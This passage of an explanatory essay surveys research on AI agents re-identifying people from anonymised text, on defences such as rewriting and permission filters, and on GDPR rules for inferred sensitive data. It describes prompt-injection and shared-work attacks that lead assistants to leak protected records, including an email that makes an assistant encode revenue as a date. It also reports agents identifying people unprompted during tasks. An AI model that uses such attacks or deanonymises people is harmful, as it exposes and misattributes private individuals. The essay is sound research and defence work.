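Most of the gain at 99% precision comes from the reasoning step. An embedding search can find two database engineers in Berlin who look almost the same, but it is poor at detecting that one mentions a doctorate and the other left university early.

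The comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov designed it in the 2000s to link anonymous film ratings on Netflix to public ones elsewhere, and Lermen and colleagues had to adapt it to a list of 332 professional attributes. On Netflix data the gap is much smaller. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents identified 79.2% of people from very few ratings, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. The larger change is that a language model can start from ordinary prose, without anyone first arranging it into columns.

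People who write more are easier to identify. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each of 9,781 Reddit users' posts into two accounts, one from a general film forum and one from more specialised film forums, and tried to match each user's two accounts using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had discussed a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed at least ten.

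### Why the real rates are probably lower

Lermen and colleagues admit that their test subjects were easier to find than most people. Someone who links a LinkedIn page to a forum account probably wasn't trying to be anonymous, and may have mentioned things a more careful person would leave out. The two halves of a split Reddit account are also more alike than two accounts someone deliberately keeps separate. The researchers therefore expect their recall figures to be too high, but argue that wrong matches should be no more common among ordinary accounts.

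That argument is weaker when few of the people sought have an account. All 987 people in the LinkedIn test had one in the pool. Using the split Reddit accounts, the team estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had an account, the system would still find at least 9% of those who did, at 90% precision.

An attacker might search for 10 million people, of whom 1,000 have an account, and correctly match 90. For 90% precision, the attacker could make only ten wrong matches among the rest, or about one in a million. The team tested about 5,000 people who had no match. If the true error rate were one in 2,000, a test of that size would still have about a one in twelve chance of showing no errors, yet the attacker would make about 5,000 wrong matches to get 90 right ones. The researchers do call their conclusion a conjecture.

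They also can't rule out that the models had read some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts during training. Recall rose from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision when the model reasoned for longer, so memory alone doesn't explain the results, but it may have helped.

### What the text supplies and what the model already knows

The guess about Melbourne depends on both the comment, which is permitted text, and side knowledge, a fact about Melbourne's roads. Side knowledge can also be about the writer. A model trained on a scientist's web page may identify her from a description of her project without looking anything up.

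Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how often language models can identify a person from an interview with the names removed. They collected public information about 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their real identities, and had a language model write an invented interview with each of them. Reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The best five of 15 model setups all used web search and identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without search, three freely downloadable models still identified 15% to 28%.

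In 184 interviews, Kimi K3, one of the three models, put the right name into a query before any search result could have supplied it, which shows that the name didn't come from the search. When the researchers repeated those interviews without search, the model still got 81% right, compared with 25% for people whose names had first appeared in its search results. Wen and Li estimate that a defence aimed only at search would leave about half of this model's successes intact. A company's rule against looking people up restricts only access, so an assistant can follow it and still identify the person.

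The subjects had all discussed themselves in public and had websites, so these percentages don't apply to people with little about them online.

### Inference or a good guess

As in the dispute over the census reconstruction, a correct inference may be no more than a good guess. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) gives a way to test for this in models trained on tables of personal records. Imputation is the ordinary statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the known ones. If a patient's ethnicity is missing, the analyst picks the most probable value given details such as the patient's age, address and diagnosis.

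The test compares two attackers who know the same things about a person and have the same sample of other people's records. One uses only this information, which gives the imputation baseline. The other can also use the trained model, so any extra success has to come from the model.

In one experiment on Texas hospital records, each attacker picked the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows what share of them were Hispanic. A black-box attacker can only query the model, while a white-box attacker can also examine its internal workings.

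| Records available to the attacker | Imputation | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the model adds almost nothing to what the attacker can infer, because the attacker can learn the population's patterns from the sample. With only 50, imputation does poorly, and the white-box attacker gets about twice as many right as imputation does. The model mainly reveals the pattern that connects ethnicity with the other columns, and this pattern works equally well on patients whose records were never in the training data. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, for the reason given in the smoking argument.

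Jayaraman and Evans don't conclude that such inferences are harmless. An attacker who learns the pattern from the model can infer something about a patient that they couldn't infer before. Deleting one patient's record would do little to prevent this, so the hospital would have to restrict access to the model instead.

The same comparison works for text. We can ask a model to guess the writer's attributes with and without the comments and measure how much the comments improve its accuracy. For attributes with few possible values, such as sex, raw accuracy is not very informative because the baseline is already high. For names the baseline is close to zero, so guesses based on the typical Hacker News user can't explain getting 226 of 338 names right.

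### Facts that no training document states

Even if a developer removes every document that states a fact from a model's training data, the model may still infer the fact from what remains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between a known city and a place called "City 50337", such as that it is 16,900 km from Sydney.

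Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third circle shows which one is the city. The statements identify Paris only when combined. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added small errors to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had seen before.

After this training, the model could often name the city, its country and a typical local food, although the question included none of the distance statements and the model wrote out no reasoning. For their version of the imputation baseline, the researchers asked the same question about the other code-named cities and counted how often the model gave the answer that was right for Paris. The model consistently did better than this baseline.

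The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated facts. The model failed completely on some mathematical functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both are now old. The researchers left open whether the effect matters for harder facts in ordinary training data.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines whether models can use facts stated in earlier training data to explain examples they are given later. It cites a study by Betley and colleagues in which models could infer and describe the behaviour they were being trained to display. Such inference makes a rule about what a model may know hard to enforce by editing its training set, because the editor must find the clues as well as the forbidden fact.

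### Rewriting a text before release

The usual way to anonymise a text is to run software that masks names, places, dates and similar items. Wen and Li tested this and several stronger methods on 143 of their interviews, using twelve model setups. They chose only interviews in which at least one setup had already identified the person, so the identification rates before anonymisation are high. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra are 2026 models.

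| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting | Average of 12 setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.2% | 95.1% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar items masked | 0.42% | 85.3% | 79.0% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 45.9% |
| Identifying passages removed | 2.64% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 56.6% | 46.2% | 34.2% |

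Masking does little because a role, a project and a span of years can identify someone even when no name appears. The researchers trained a small model to find the identifying passages, using records of earlier attacks that included what the attackers had searched for. False details worked about as well on average, but they make the interview untrue. Some models also detected the contradictions and disregarded them as transcription errors.

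*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) also measured how much useful information survives anonymization. It used 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection, each of which an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. The table shows how many interviewees GPT-5.4-mini identified after each treatment, and what share of the facts about them and their views another model could still recover.

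| Treatment | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Names and similar items masked | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting until a model can't infer eight standard attributes | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 140 per word | 10 | 59.3% |
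| Random word replacement, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |

The detailed instructions did worse than the minimal ones, probably because they also told the model what to preserve. AURA does better than repeated rewriting mainly because it doesn't rely on a fixed list of attributes. A model with web search first looks for whatever might identify this person, and AURA then rewrites only the passages that reveal it. The methods in the last two rows use differential privacy. Only the stricter version stopped every identification, and it did so by destroying the text. Li and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker may find clues that the attackers in their tests missed.

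Rewriting a text also makes its writer's attributes harder to infer. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o revised invented posts using a step-by-step account of how a model might deduce each attribute. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 68% to 24% on one collection of posts and from 68% to 35% on another.

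Against an older model, Llama 2, the same approach reduced correct guesses about location from 74% to 7%, but correct guesses about gender only from 79% to 53%. If the writers were about evenly split between men and women, random guesses would be right half the time, so the rewritten posts revealed almost nothing about gender. Yan and colleagues nevertheless regard the smaller drop as a weakness of rewriting. They propose appending a string of characters that makes some models refuse to guess. This brought overall accuracy below 7% on the open models they tested, but an attacker who notices the string can delete it.

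A text's style can help identify its author even when the text contains no personal details. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tried to identify who wrote news articles. When their agent had to find candidates on the web, its list of 20 included the true author for only 1.2% of articles. When it had a prepared database of journalists and samples of their work, the list included the true author for 78.1%. Style is therefore most useful to someone who already has samples of the author's writing.

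A chatbot company holds a collection of past conversations for every regular user. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied services that strip users' names from their prompts before passing them on. By comparing embeddings of anonymous conversations with those of earlier ones, the researchers could link at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for about 50% to 75% of users in a collection of programming sessions, even after the text was changed. For general chats, the figure was at most about 10%. Both results allow the attacker to wrongly accept 10% of outsiders, which is too many for picking one person out of a large crowd.

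### Telling the model not to identify anyone

An operator can also instruct the model to protect privacy instead of changing the text. In Wen and Li's test, this reduced the average identification rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting stopped naming people, while GPT-5 Mini at its lowest still named 58.0% correctly. The instruction offers no protection against an attacker, who can leave it out.

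The instruction also had less effect on what the models found out than on what they wrote, so it worked as an incomplete use rule and hardly at all as a knowledge rule. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. In 58% of those cases, the reply still described the person, for instance by occupation, institution and field of research. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name but retrieved it for 62% of the interviews.

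### What removing names protects

Removing names stops someone from finding a person by searching a collection for their name, and it is enough to protect many people who say little that is distinctive. Li and colleagues' attack found convincing evidence of identity in 53 of the 1,250 interviews in a published set, or only about 4%. People are most at risk when their work, location and history also appear together on a public page.

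Masking names offers less protection against inferences about what a person is like. The writer who mentioned being stuck behind a hook turn gave no name, and software that masks place names would find nothing to mask. European privacy law also covers text that doesn't name a person if that person is still identifiable.

Misidentification can also harm bystanders. When Wen and Li's models retrieved the right name but did not choose it, they named a specific wrong person in 81.6% of cases. An interviewee's complaints about an employer could then be attributed to a stranger.

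The protection also weakens over time, because nobody can withdraw a text once others have copied it, and newer models can identify more people. Using web search on the same 143 unmasked interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42.0% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95.1%. Someone who judged a redacted interview safe in early 2025 would have based that judgment on the weaker model.

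The second source can be a company's own records instead of the web. Suppose Dana's company runs an anonymous staff survey, and one reply complains about having to cancel the Lisbon trip and about meetings that always fall on Thursdays. The staffing assistant can read the survey, the calendars and the expense claims. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes identify people during ordinary tasks without being asked. An assistant asked only to summarise the survey might therefore work out which reply is Dana's.

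## AI assistants working across documents with different permissions

To connect an anonymous survey reply with Dana, an assistant has to combine files that her company protects one at a time. The usual safeguard for assistants that work across such files is permission-filtered retrieval, which gives the assistant only the documents that the person asking may open. It works roughly as follows:

1. An employee asks a question, and the software searches an index for documents with a similar meaning.
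2. It discards any document that the employee has no permission to open.
3. It adds the remaining documents to the question and passes everything to the language model.
4. The model writes an answer.

The index needs the same permissions as the files, since embeddings can sometimes be turned back into text. Checking permissions only after the search can also reveal information. If the software picks the ten best matches and then discards seven the employee isn't allowed to see, the employee may infer from the short list that seven restricted documents concern the same subject.

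*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) moves the permission check into a separate program between the assistant and the documents. The program uses the user's role, the patients or staff the user is responsible for, and each document's label. It never receives the question, so the question's wording can't change its decision. The team tested every combination of 24 imaginary users and 105 invented clinic documents, and all 2,520 decisions matched the written policy. This mainly checks that the code works, since a fixed program should apply a fixed policy correctly every time.

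The assistant cannot disclose a record it was never given, but it may still disclose a fact in that record if it can infer the fact from other documents. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that their design controls only which records the assistant receives, and does not control what it says.

### A closure that no permitted document mentions

Tom leads a team in the Leeds office of an imaginary company. The board has decided to close the office next March, and only six people may open the board paper. Tom asks the company's assistant whether to renew his team's parking contract for a year or pay by the month. The assistant finds three relevant documents that he may open:

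- A property list shows that the Leeds lease ends on 31 March.
- A staffing notice freezes hiring in Leeds but nowhere else.
- The travel budget pays for 40 weekly rail tickets from Leeds to Manchester, starting in April.

Each clue has an innocent explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the company's offices close in any year, and that the three clues are 4, 5 and 6 times as common at offices that are about to close. If the clues are otherwise independent, the lease date raises the probability of closure to 17%, the hiring freeze then raises it to 51%, and the rail tickets to 86%. The assistant advises Tom to pay by the month because the office will probably close in March.

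The permission filter worked correctly, yet Tom has learned what the board paper says.

### Noninterference

Computer security has a stricter standard than permission to open a file. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For stored data, this means that changing the protected inputs must leave the visible outputs unchanged. If H stands for the protected inputs, L for the permitted ones, and f(H, L) for what the user sees, then

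f(H₁, L) = f(H₂, L)

for every L and every pair H₁ and H₂. A language model may word the same answer differently each time, so in its case the probabilities of the possible outputs must stay the same.

Tom's case passes this test for the same reason as Dana's. The assistant never reads the board paper, so it would give the same advice even if the plan in the paper were to keep the Leeds office open.

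The definition keeps L fixed while H changes. In the real company, L and H would change together, because a board that planned to keep the office would not have frozen hiring there or bought the rail tickets. We could account for this by treating the staffing notice and the travel budget as protected inputs too, but then Tom couldn't find out whether he may hire anyone.

### Labels that follow the data

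Because nobody can test a system with every possible set of protected documents, information-flow control relies on rules. If the system applies them everywhere, these rules keep protected documents from affecting what unauthorised people see. Each document has a label, such as "all staff" or "board only". The assistant takes on the strictest label of any document it has read, and everything it writes inherits that label. Before the assistant sends anything, a program checks whether the recipient may see material with that label.

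*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why the label has to follow the data. Alice may see her own salary and that of Bob, who reports to her, but not Charlie's. She asks an assistant for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's if he doesn't. She is entitled to see either salary, so a check on the number alone would let it through. But she can tell from which salary she gets whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. If she knows that he earns between $50,000 and $150,000, she can find his salary to the dollar by asking 17 such questions with different limits.

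This breaks noninterference, because raising Charlie's salary from $95,000 to $105,000 changes what Alice sees. Labels prevent this by applying Charlie's restrictions to the answer, as well as Alice's and Bob's, because the assistant had to read Charlie's salary to choose an answer. AgentCrypt enforces these restrictions by encrypting the answer so that only someone entitled to see every input can read it.

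The researchers ran 914 scenarios, including 40 with conditional questions of this kind. The assistants did the task correctly in about 84% of them, and no scenario exposed protected data to the wrong person. The encryption doesn't depend on the model reasoning well. In one group of tests, data passed through a chain of assistants that got the recipient wrong about half the time, but the wrong recipients couldn't decrypt what they received. Somebody has to tag the data with permissions beforehand, and the system stops if a tag is missing.

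The rule is too strict for ordinary statistics, because only someone entitled to see all 50 salaries in a department could see their average. AgentCrypt therefore lets administrators approve particular calculations and set separate permissions for the results. This again allows the subtraction attack that revealed Dodd's salary. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't limit what people can infer from results they are allowed to see, and they suggest adding differential privacy.

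### A scheme with three levels

A personal assistant that answers messages from outsiders has to decide what it may tell each of them. Many defences leave this decision to the assistant's language model and instruct it to check for consent. An outsider can get around these defences by making a disclosure look like routine shared work, so that the model doesn't identify it as needing consent. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) proposes FlowSeal, a system that moves the decision out of the conversation.

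FlowSeal has three levels: protected records at the top, the assistant's working memory in the middle once the assistant has read a protected record, and outside recipients at the bottom. A summary takes the strictest label among its sources. The labels come from existing ownership data, such as an email's sender or a file's permissions, so the assistant doesn't have to judge what is sensitive.

Strictly applied, these labels would stop the assistant from sending an outsider anything at all after it had read a single protected record. FlowSeal provides a way out:

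1. A program outside the assistant intercepts every outgoing message and every edit to a shared file.
2. If the recipient is someone the owner of the records already trusts, the program lets the text through.
3. Otherwise, a separate language model compares the text with the relevant protected records and answers only "safe" or "blocked".
4. If it answers "blocked", the assistant can ask the owner to approve the release.

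Shim and colleagues prove that information derived from a protected record can reach an unapproved recipient only if a separate model wrongly outputs "safe". They compare this to the military rule that someone who has read secret papers may not write in a less secret file.

Three shared-work attacks extracted between 44% and 76% of the sensitive items when the defence was an elaborate set of consent instructions. They extracted between 0.5% and 2.3% against FlowSeal, and no attack in the study extracted more than 3.3% against it. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other five defences.

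FlowSeal did much worse when sharing was appropriate. In another test, the owners were willing to approve requests for their records, but it delivered only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. The researchers attribute this mainly to the assistant asking for approval less often.

They also switched off parts of the system and repeated one of the attacks.

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
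|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception of outgoing text | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Separate model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Separate model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The third row shows the results when FlowSeal uses labels without judging content. The labels stop nearly all leaks, but they also stop all useful work, because the owners in this test ignored every request for approval. Much of FlowSeal's usefulness therefore comes from a language model's judgement of each message rather than from the labels.

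### Why the closure keeps a low label

All three documents about Leeds are labeled "all staff". The assistant has read nothing with a stricter label, so its conclusion that the office will probably close is also labeled "all staff", and the system sends it to Tom.

Suppose one of the six people who may open the board paper asks the assistant to write to Tom about parking. If the assistant reads the paper and writes the same sentence about Leeds, the system labels the sentence "board only" and blocks it. The two sentences would do the same harm, but the system treats them differently because its labels record only where a sentence's information came from.

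The system applies its dependence rule correctly, since only the sentence written with the board paper depends on the protected source. To block the other sentence, the company would need a rule about what Tom may come to know or what the assistant may tell him.

### Checking everyone in the conversation

Permission-filtered retrieval normally checks only the permissions of the person asking, although the answer may go to someone else. In *Position* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft propose participant-aware access control, which requires every participant to have permission to open everything the assistant uses. If a director asks for a draft reply to Tom, the assistant may use only documents that both of them can open, unless the director expressly agrees to more.

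This rule governs what the assistant reads. It can prevent leaks that checking the finished text would miss, because a message can convey a secret without appearing to. The researchers describe an incoming email with hidden instructions that lead the assistant to look up a project's revenue and express it as a date. The user sees only a suggestion to meet on 7 May and approves it, but the sender learns that the revenue is $7 million. A filter for financial figures would probably miss this. Under the rule, the assistant never reads the revenue, because the sender may not see it, and so can't encode it in the reply.

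The same principle applies to fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents. Employees may use the resulting model only if they may open every document in its training data, so adding documents can reduce the number of users. For example, suppose all 1,000 employees may open 2,000 documents, and 40 people in finance may open another 3,000. A model trained on the 2,000 shared documents can serve everyone, but one trained on all 5,000 can serve only the 40 people in finance. The researchers suggest maximising the number of users multiplied by the number of documents, which is 2 million for the first model and 200,000 for the second. Finding the best combination can take impractically long in a large company, so they use a shortcut that starts from the access lists already in use. Microsoft offers a version of this approach in Copilot Tuning.

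Bhatt and colleagues rely on a guarantee rather than on measured leak rates. They require that the model give users no unauthorised information, and consider this met if the users may open all the training documents. That follows only if "unauthorised information" means the contents of unauthorised documents. Tom may open the property list, the staffing notice and the travel budget, so he could use a model trained on all three. That model might connect them, much as the model in *Connecting the Dots* identified Paris from scattered distances.

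### Training the model to adjust its answers

Splitting documents by permission is hard when a single report contains both public and confidential facts. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) instead let the model read everything and train it to give each user a suitable amount of detail, which they call graduated disclosure.

The invented company records have eight layers, from public descriptions to board decisions. An intern is allowed to see one layer, an analyst three, a department manager six and an executive all eight. When asked about a new mobile app, the model might give an intern only the app's purpose. An analyst might also get the development cost, a manager the technical design as well, and an executive all of this plus the plan to undercut a competitor.

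The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that score well. Answers scored well if they had the right level of detail for the user's role, and lost points if another language model found a forbidden fact in them, even one that was paraphrased or given as a rounded figure. In the table, a good answer is correct and leaks nothing. The table compares the trained models with the same models given only written instructions.

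| Records and model | Leaks, instructions only | Leaks, trained | Good answers, instructions only | Good answers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.5% | 6.3% | 48.5% | 90.3% |
| Company, Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6% | 14.8% | 50.8% | 81.8% |
| Company, Gemma 3 12B | 48.9% | 16.6% | 17.6% | 78.1% |
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 14B | 58.1% | 9.7% | 35.7% | 85.9% |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 53.1% |
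| Medical, Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 27.2% | 38.3% | 67.7% |

These averages understate the leaks to people with restricted access. A quarter of the questions about company records came from executives, to whom the model can't leak anything. Excluding those questions raises the 6.3% to about 8%. A third of the medical questions came from staff with full access, and excluding those raises Llama's 38.4% to about 58%. The models are small and fairly old, but even 8% is a lot for an assistant that answers hundreds of questions a day. Permission-filtered retrieval would have kept the restricted text away from the model.

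Graduated disclosure restricts what the assistant says in its answer. The model writes its reasoning separately and may use any fact there. In principle this suits Tom's case better than source labels do, because the penalty depends on what the answer reveals rather than where the model found it. But the experiment doesn't test this. The researchers built the records so that nobody could infer the facts in a higher layer from those in a lower one. The forbidden facts were also always in the text the model read during training, so we don't know whether it would withhold a closure it had inferred.

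### Training the model to check permissions first

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out a permission check before it answers. The model first lists the permissions that the question, the retrieved documents and any software tools require. It then states the user's permissions, decides whether they are sufficient, and either answers or refuses. The training examples include users with the right permissions, the wrong permissions or none.

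The team tested three small models on five collections of questions and tasks, using school subjects, document titles and types of phone operation as permissions. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. On authorised ones, their accuracy ranged from 1.5 percentage points above that of ordinary fine-tuned models to 10.3 points below, and most results were within about seven points. The written check appears to control the outcome. When the researchers inserted a false statement into it, for example that the user lacked permission, one model went from never refusing to always refusing.

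This method controls only whether the assistant answers, because the model already has the documents when it makes the check. The decision depends on which permissions the request needs, and Tom has permission for all three documents. If he asked whether Leeds was closing, the model might classify the question as a board matter and refuse. But he asks about parking, and the model makes its check before it writes the answer that mentions the closure.

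### Labelling the conclusion itself

The company could label the assistant's statements by their meaning. Any statement that the Leeds office will probably close would then be "board only", regardless of which documents the assistant had read. But someone must decide how sensitive the statement is. A document usually has an owner who can set its permissions, but this statement has no owner because it doesn't appear in any document.

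A language model could make the decision, but Thornton and colleagues found that models do this poorly even for whole documents. They asked six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them in two settings, to label the 105 clinic documents. The models chose the same sensitivity category as the researchers for 78% to 86% of the documents, but exactly the same list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Each model labelled the documents five times, and 13 to 124 of its 2,520 access decisions varied between runs. A majority vote of the five runs didn't reliably help.

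The correct answers in this test may reflect one person's judgement, and another expert might have chosen different roles, but that can't explain why individual models gave inconsistent answers. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to the fact that a text shows its subject but not who the organisation wants to read it. A single sentence about Leeds would give the models less information than they had in this test, which included each document's title, type and full contents.

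A checker could compare the sentence with the board paper, much as FlowSeal compares messages with protected records. But if it blocked the sentence only when the board had decided to close Leeds, a block would confirm the guess, like the refusal that revealed Bob's diagnosis. To avoid this, the checker would have to ignore the board paper and block all speculation about closures, including about offices that are staying open.

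The assistant would also need a threshold. The probability that Leeds will close is 17% after one clue, 51% after two and 86% after three, and the documents don't show at what probability the closure becomes a board matter. A system could track such probabilities, as Angerona does for database queries, but it would need a model of how offices close.

A company could also label combinations in advance, so that the lease date, the hiring freeze and the travel budget are each open to all staff but restricted together. But 10,000 documents form about 167 billion possible sets of three. Nobody can review them all, and picking out the dangerous ones requires anticipating what someone could infer from them.

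Thornton and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having a language model describe each document and a responsible person decide who may read it. This is practical for documents, which the person can label once. But an assistant keeps drawing new conclusions, and someone would have to judge each one while the user waited. Even then, labelling a conclusion would restrict only what the assistant tells Tom, because he can still open all three documents and work out the closure himself.

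## Privacy law on inferred data

To stop Tom from working out the closure, his company would have to restrict every document that hints at it, including some his team needs. European privacy law takes roughly this approach to certain facts about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, combining and publishing it. Article 9 forbids processing special category data, such as data about health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and duties under employment law. A company's ordinary business interests can justify much other processing, but they aren't among the exceptions. How much processing Article 9 restricts therefore depends on whether the special categories cover only data that state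 such a fact or also data from which someone could infer it.

### A partner's name

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU chose the wider reading. The case arose from a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of organisations receiving public money to declare their private interests. A state ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. OT, as the judgment calls him, ran an environmental organisation and did not file a declaration. The commission ruled that he had broken the law, and he challenged the ruling in court.

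The form had no question about sexual orientation. But Lithuanian surnames usually have different endings for men and women, so a partner's name usually shows the partner's sex. Anyone who also knows the sex of the person making the declaration can infer something about the sexual orientation of both partners.

The Court ruled that publishing the name went further than the fight against corruption required. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, a general reference to the other person would have served the purpose just as well. The Court also held that the special categories include data that can reveal sexual orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

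Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, which could be read as requiring a more direct link. The Court refused to protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others because of this difference in wording. It also reasoned that the stricter rules would lose much of their effect if they did not cover indirect disclosure. It was enough that the published data would make the inference about OT possible, and nobody had to show that a reader had made it.

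### From near-certainty to probability

The inference from a partner's name is close to a deduction, but two later judgments applied the test to weaker evidence.

Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023) concerned Meta's practice of collecting data about what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and linking these data to their accounts. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop doing this without consent. Some of the sites were for gay dating, political parties or health problems. The Court held that Meta was processing special category data if the data it collected could reveal sensitive information about the user or someone else. It made no difference whether the information was correct or whether Meta wanted it. The Court left the German court to decide what particular visits revealed, which is not always obvious, since a visitor to a party's website could be a supporter,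 a journalist or an opponent.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, cites the judgment in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for the rule that a company must treat a whole dataset as special category data if it can't process the sensitive parts separately. A few visits to a clinic's website can therefore bring an entire browsing history under Article 9.

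In Lindenapotheke (2024), a German pharmacist used Amazon to sell medicines that customers could buy without a prescription, but only from a pharmacy. A competitor sued, arguing that the order data were health data and that the pharmacist lacked the customers' explicit consent. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought the link between the orders and the customers' health was too weak, partly because people also buy medicines for others. The Court disagreed and held that the orders were health data even if the medicines were only probably meant for the customer who ordered them.

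The Court did not say how probable an inference has to be. An order for migraine tablets names a product made to treat an illness, whereas Dana's leave dates and cancelled trips together made serious illness only 62% likely, and the leave dates alone made it much less likely. A court might treat the combination as health data and the leave dates alone as ordinary data, or might find both too weak. It is also unclear whose reasoning counts, since the clerk in the earlier example drew a weaker conclusion from the same files. If the leave dates are health data, the company may still use them to meet its duties under employment law, such as paying sick leave, but it would struggle to justify using them to choose a project leader.

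### The objection that everything becomes sensitive

Soon after the OT judgment, *Special category data by inference*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, described the court's interpretation as very broad and predicted that it would significantly affect organisations that process personal data.

Combined with census figures, a name and an address were enough to predict most North Carolina voters' ethnicity. If a probable inference is enough to bring data under Article 9, a florist's delivery list reveals ethnic origin, and the florist needs explicit consent or another exception to keep it. Even after a company deletes the sensitive columns from a database, other data may still stand in for them. Van Bael & Bellis warn in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that companies have to check for these proxies, and that inferences may be particularly hard to eliminate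 when a company uses machine learning. But to find out what its files reveal about people, a company has to draw the inferences that Article 9 restricts.

Regulators don't pursue florists for inferring customers' ethnicity without consent. When nearly everyone breaks a rule like this, regulators have to choose whom to enforce it against, and a company can't predict their choice by reading the law.

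Defenders of the wide reading reply that a narrower one would leave profiling uncontrolled. A data broker might hold thousands of ordinary records about a woman's shopping and movements and sell the conclusion that she is pregnant. If only direct statements counted, the broker would need her explicit consent if it asked her about the pregnancy, but might not if it inferred the pregnancy without her knowledge. This argument is persuasive about consent but overstates what the broker would gain, because the GDPR's general rules would still apply to the profile, including her right to stop its use for direct marketing.

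The UK privacy regulator's guidance has taken a middle position, in which whether data counts as sensitive depends on how certain the inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. The florist's list would then be ordinary data until someone ran it through surname software. But the EU's Court held in the Meta case that intention is irrelevant, and OT's case shows a weakness of relying on it. The ethics commission had no interest in anyone's sexual orientation, but the danger came from readers of its website, whose intentions it could neither know nor control. A test of purpose therefore works better for data an organisation keeps to itself than for data it publishes.

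### The attempt to narrow the rule

In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, nearly proposed a narrower rule. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive fact. A doctor's letter would still have qualified, but a partner's name probably would not have. The Commission removed this limit before publishing its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November.

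The proposal instead added exceptions, including one for developing and operating AI. According to a note from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, this exception applies only if a company doesn't aim to process special category data but some remain among the data anyway. Under the proposal, a company that finds such data must remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must instead stop the data from shaping the system's outputs or reaching other people. That alternative is a use rule, and it suits medical details that a developer accidentally collected from the web. It less clearly covers an assistant that reads no medical data but works out Dana's illness while planning a project, because no sensitive data remained from the collection.

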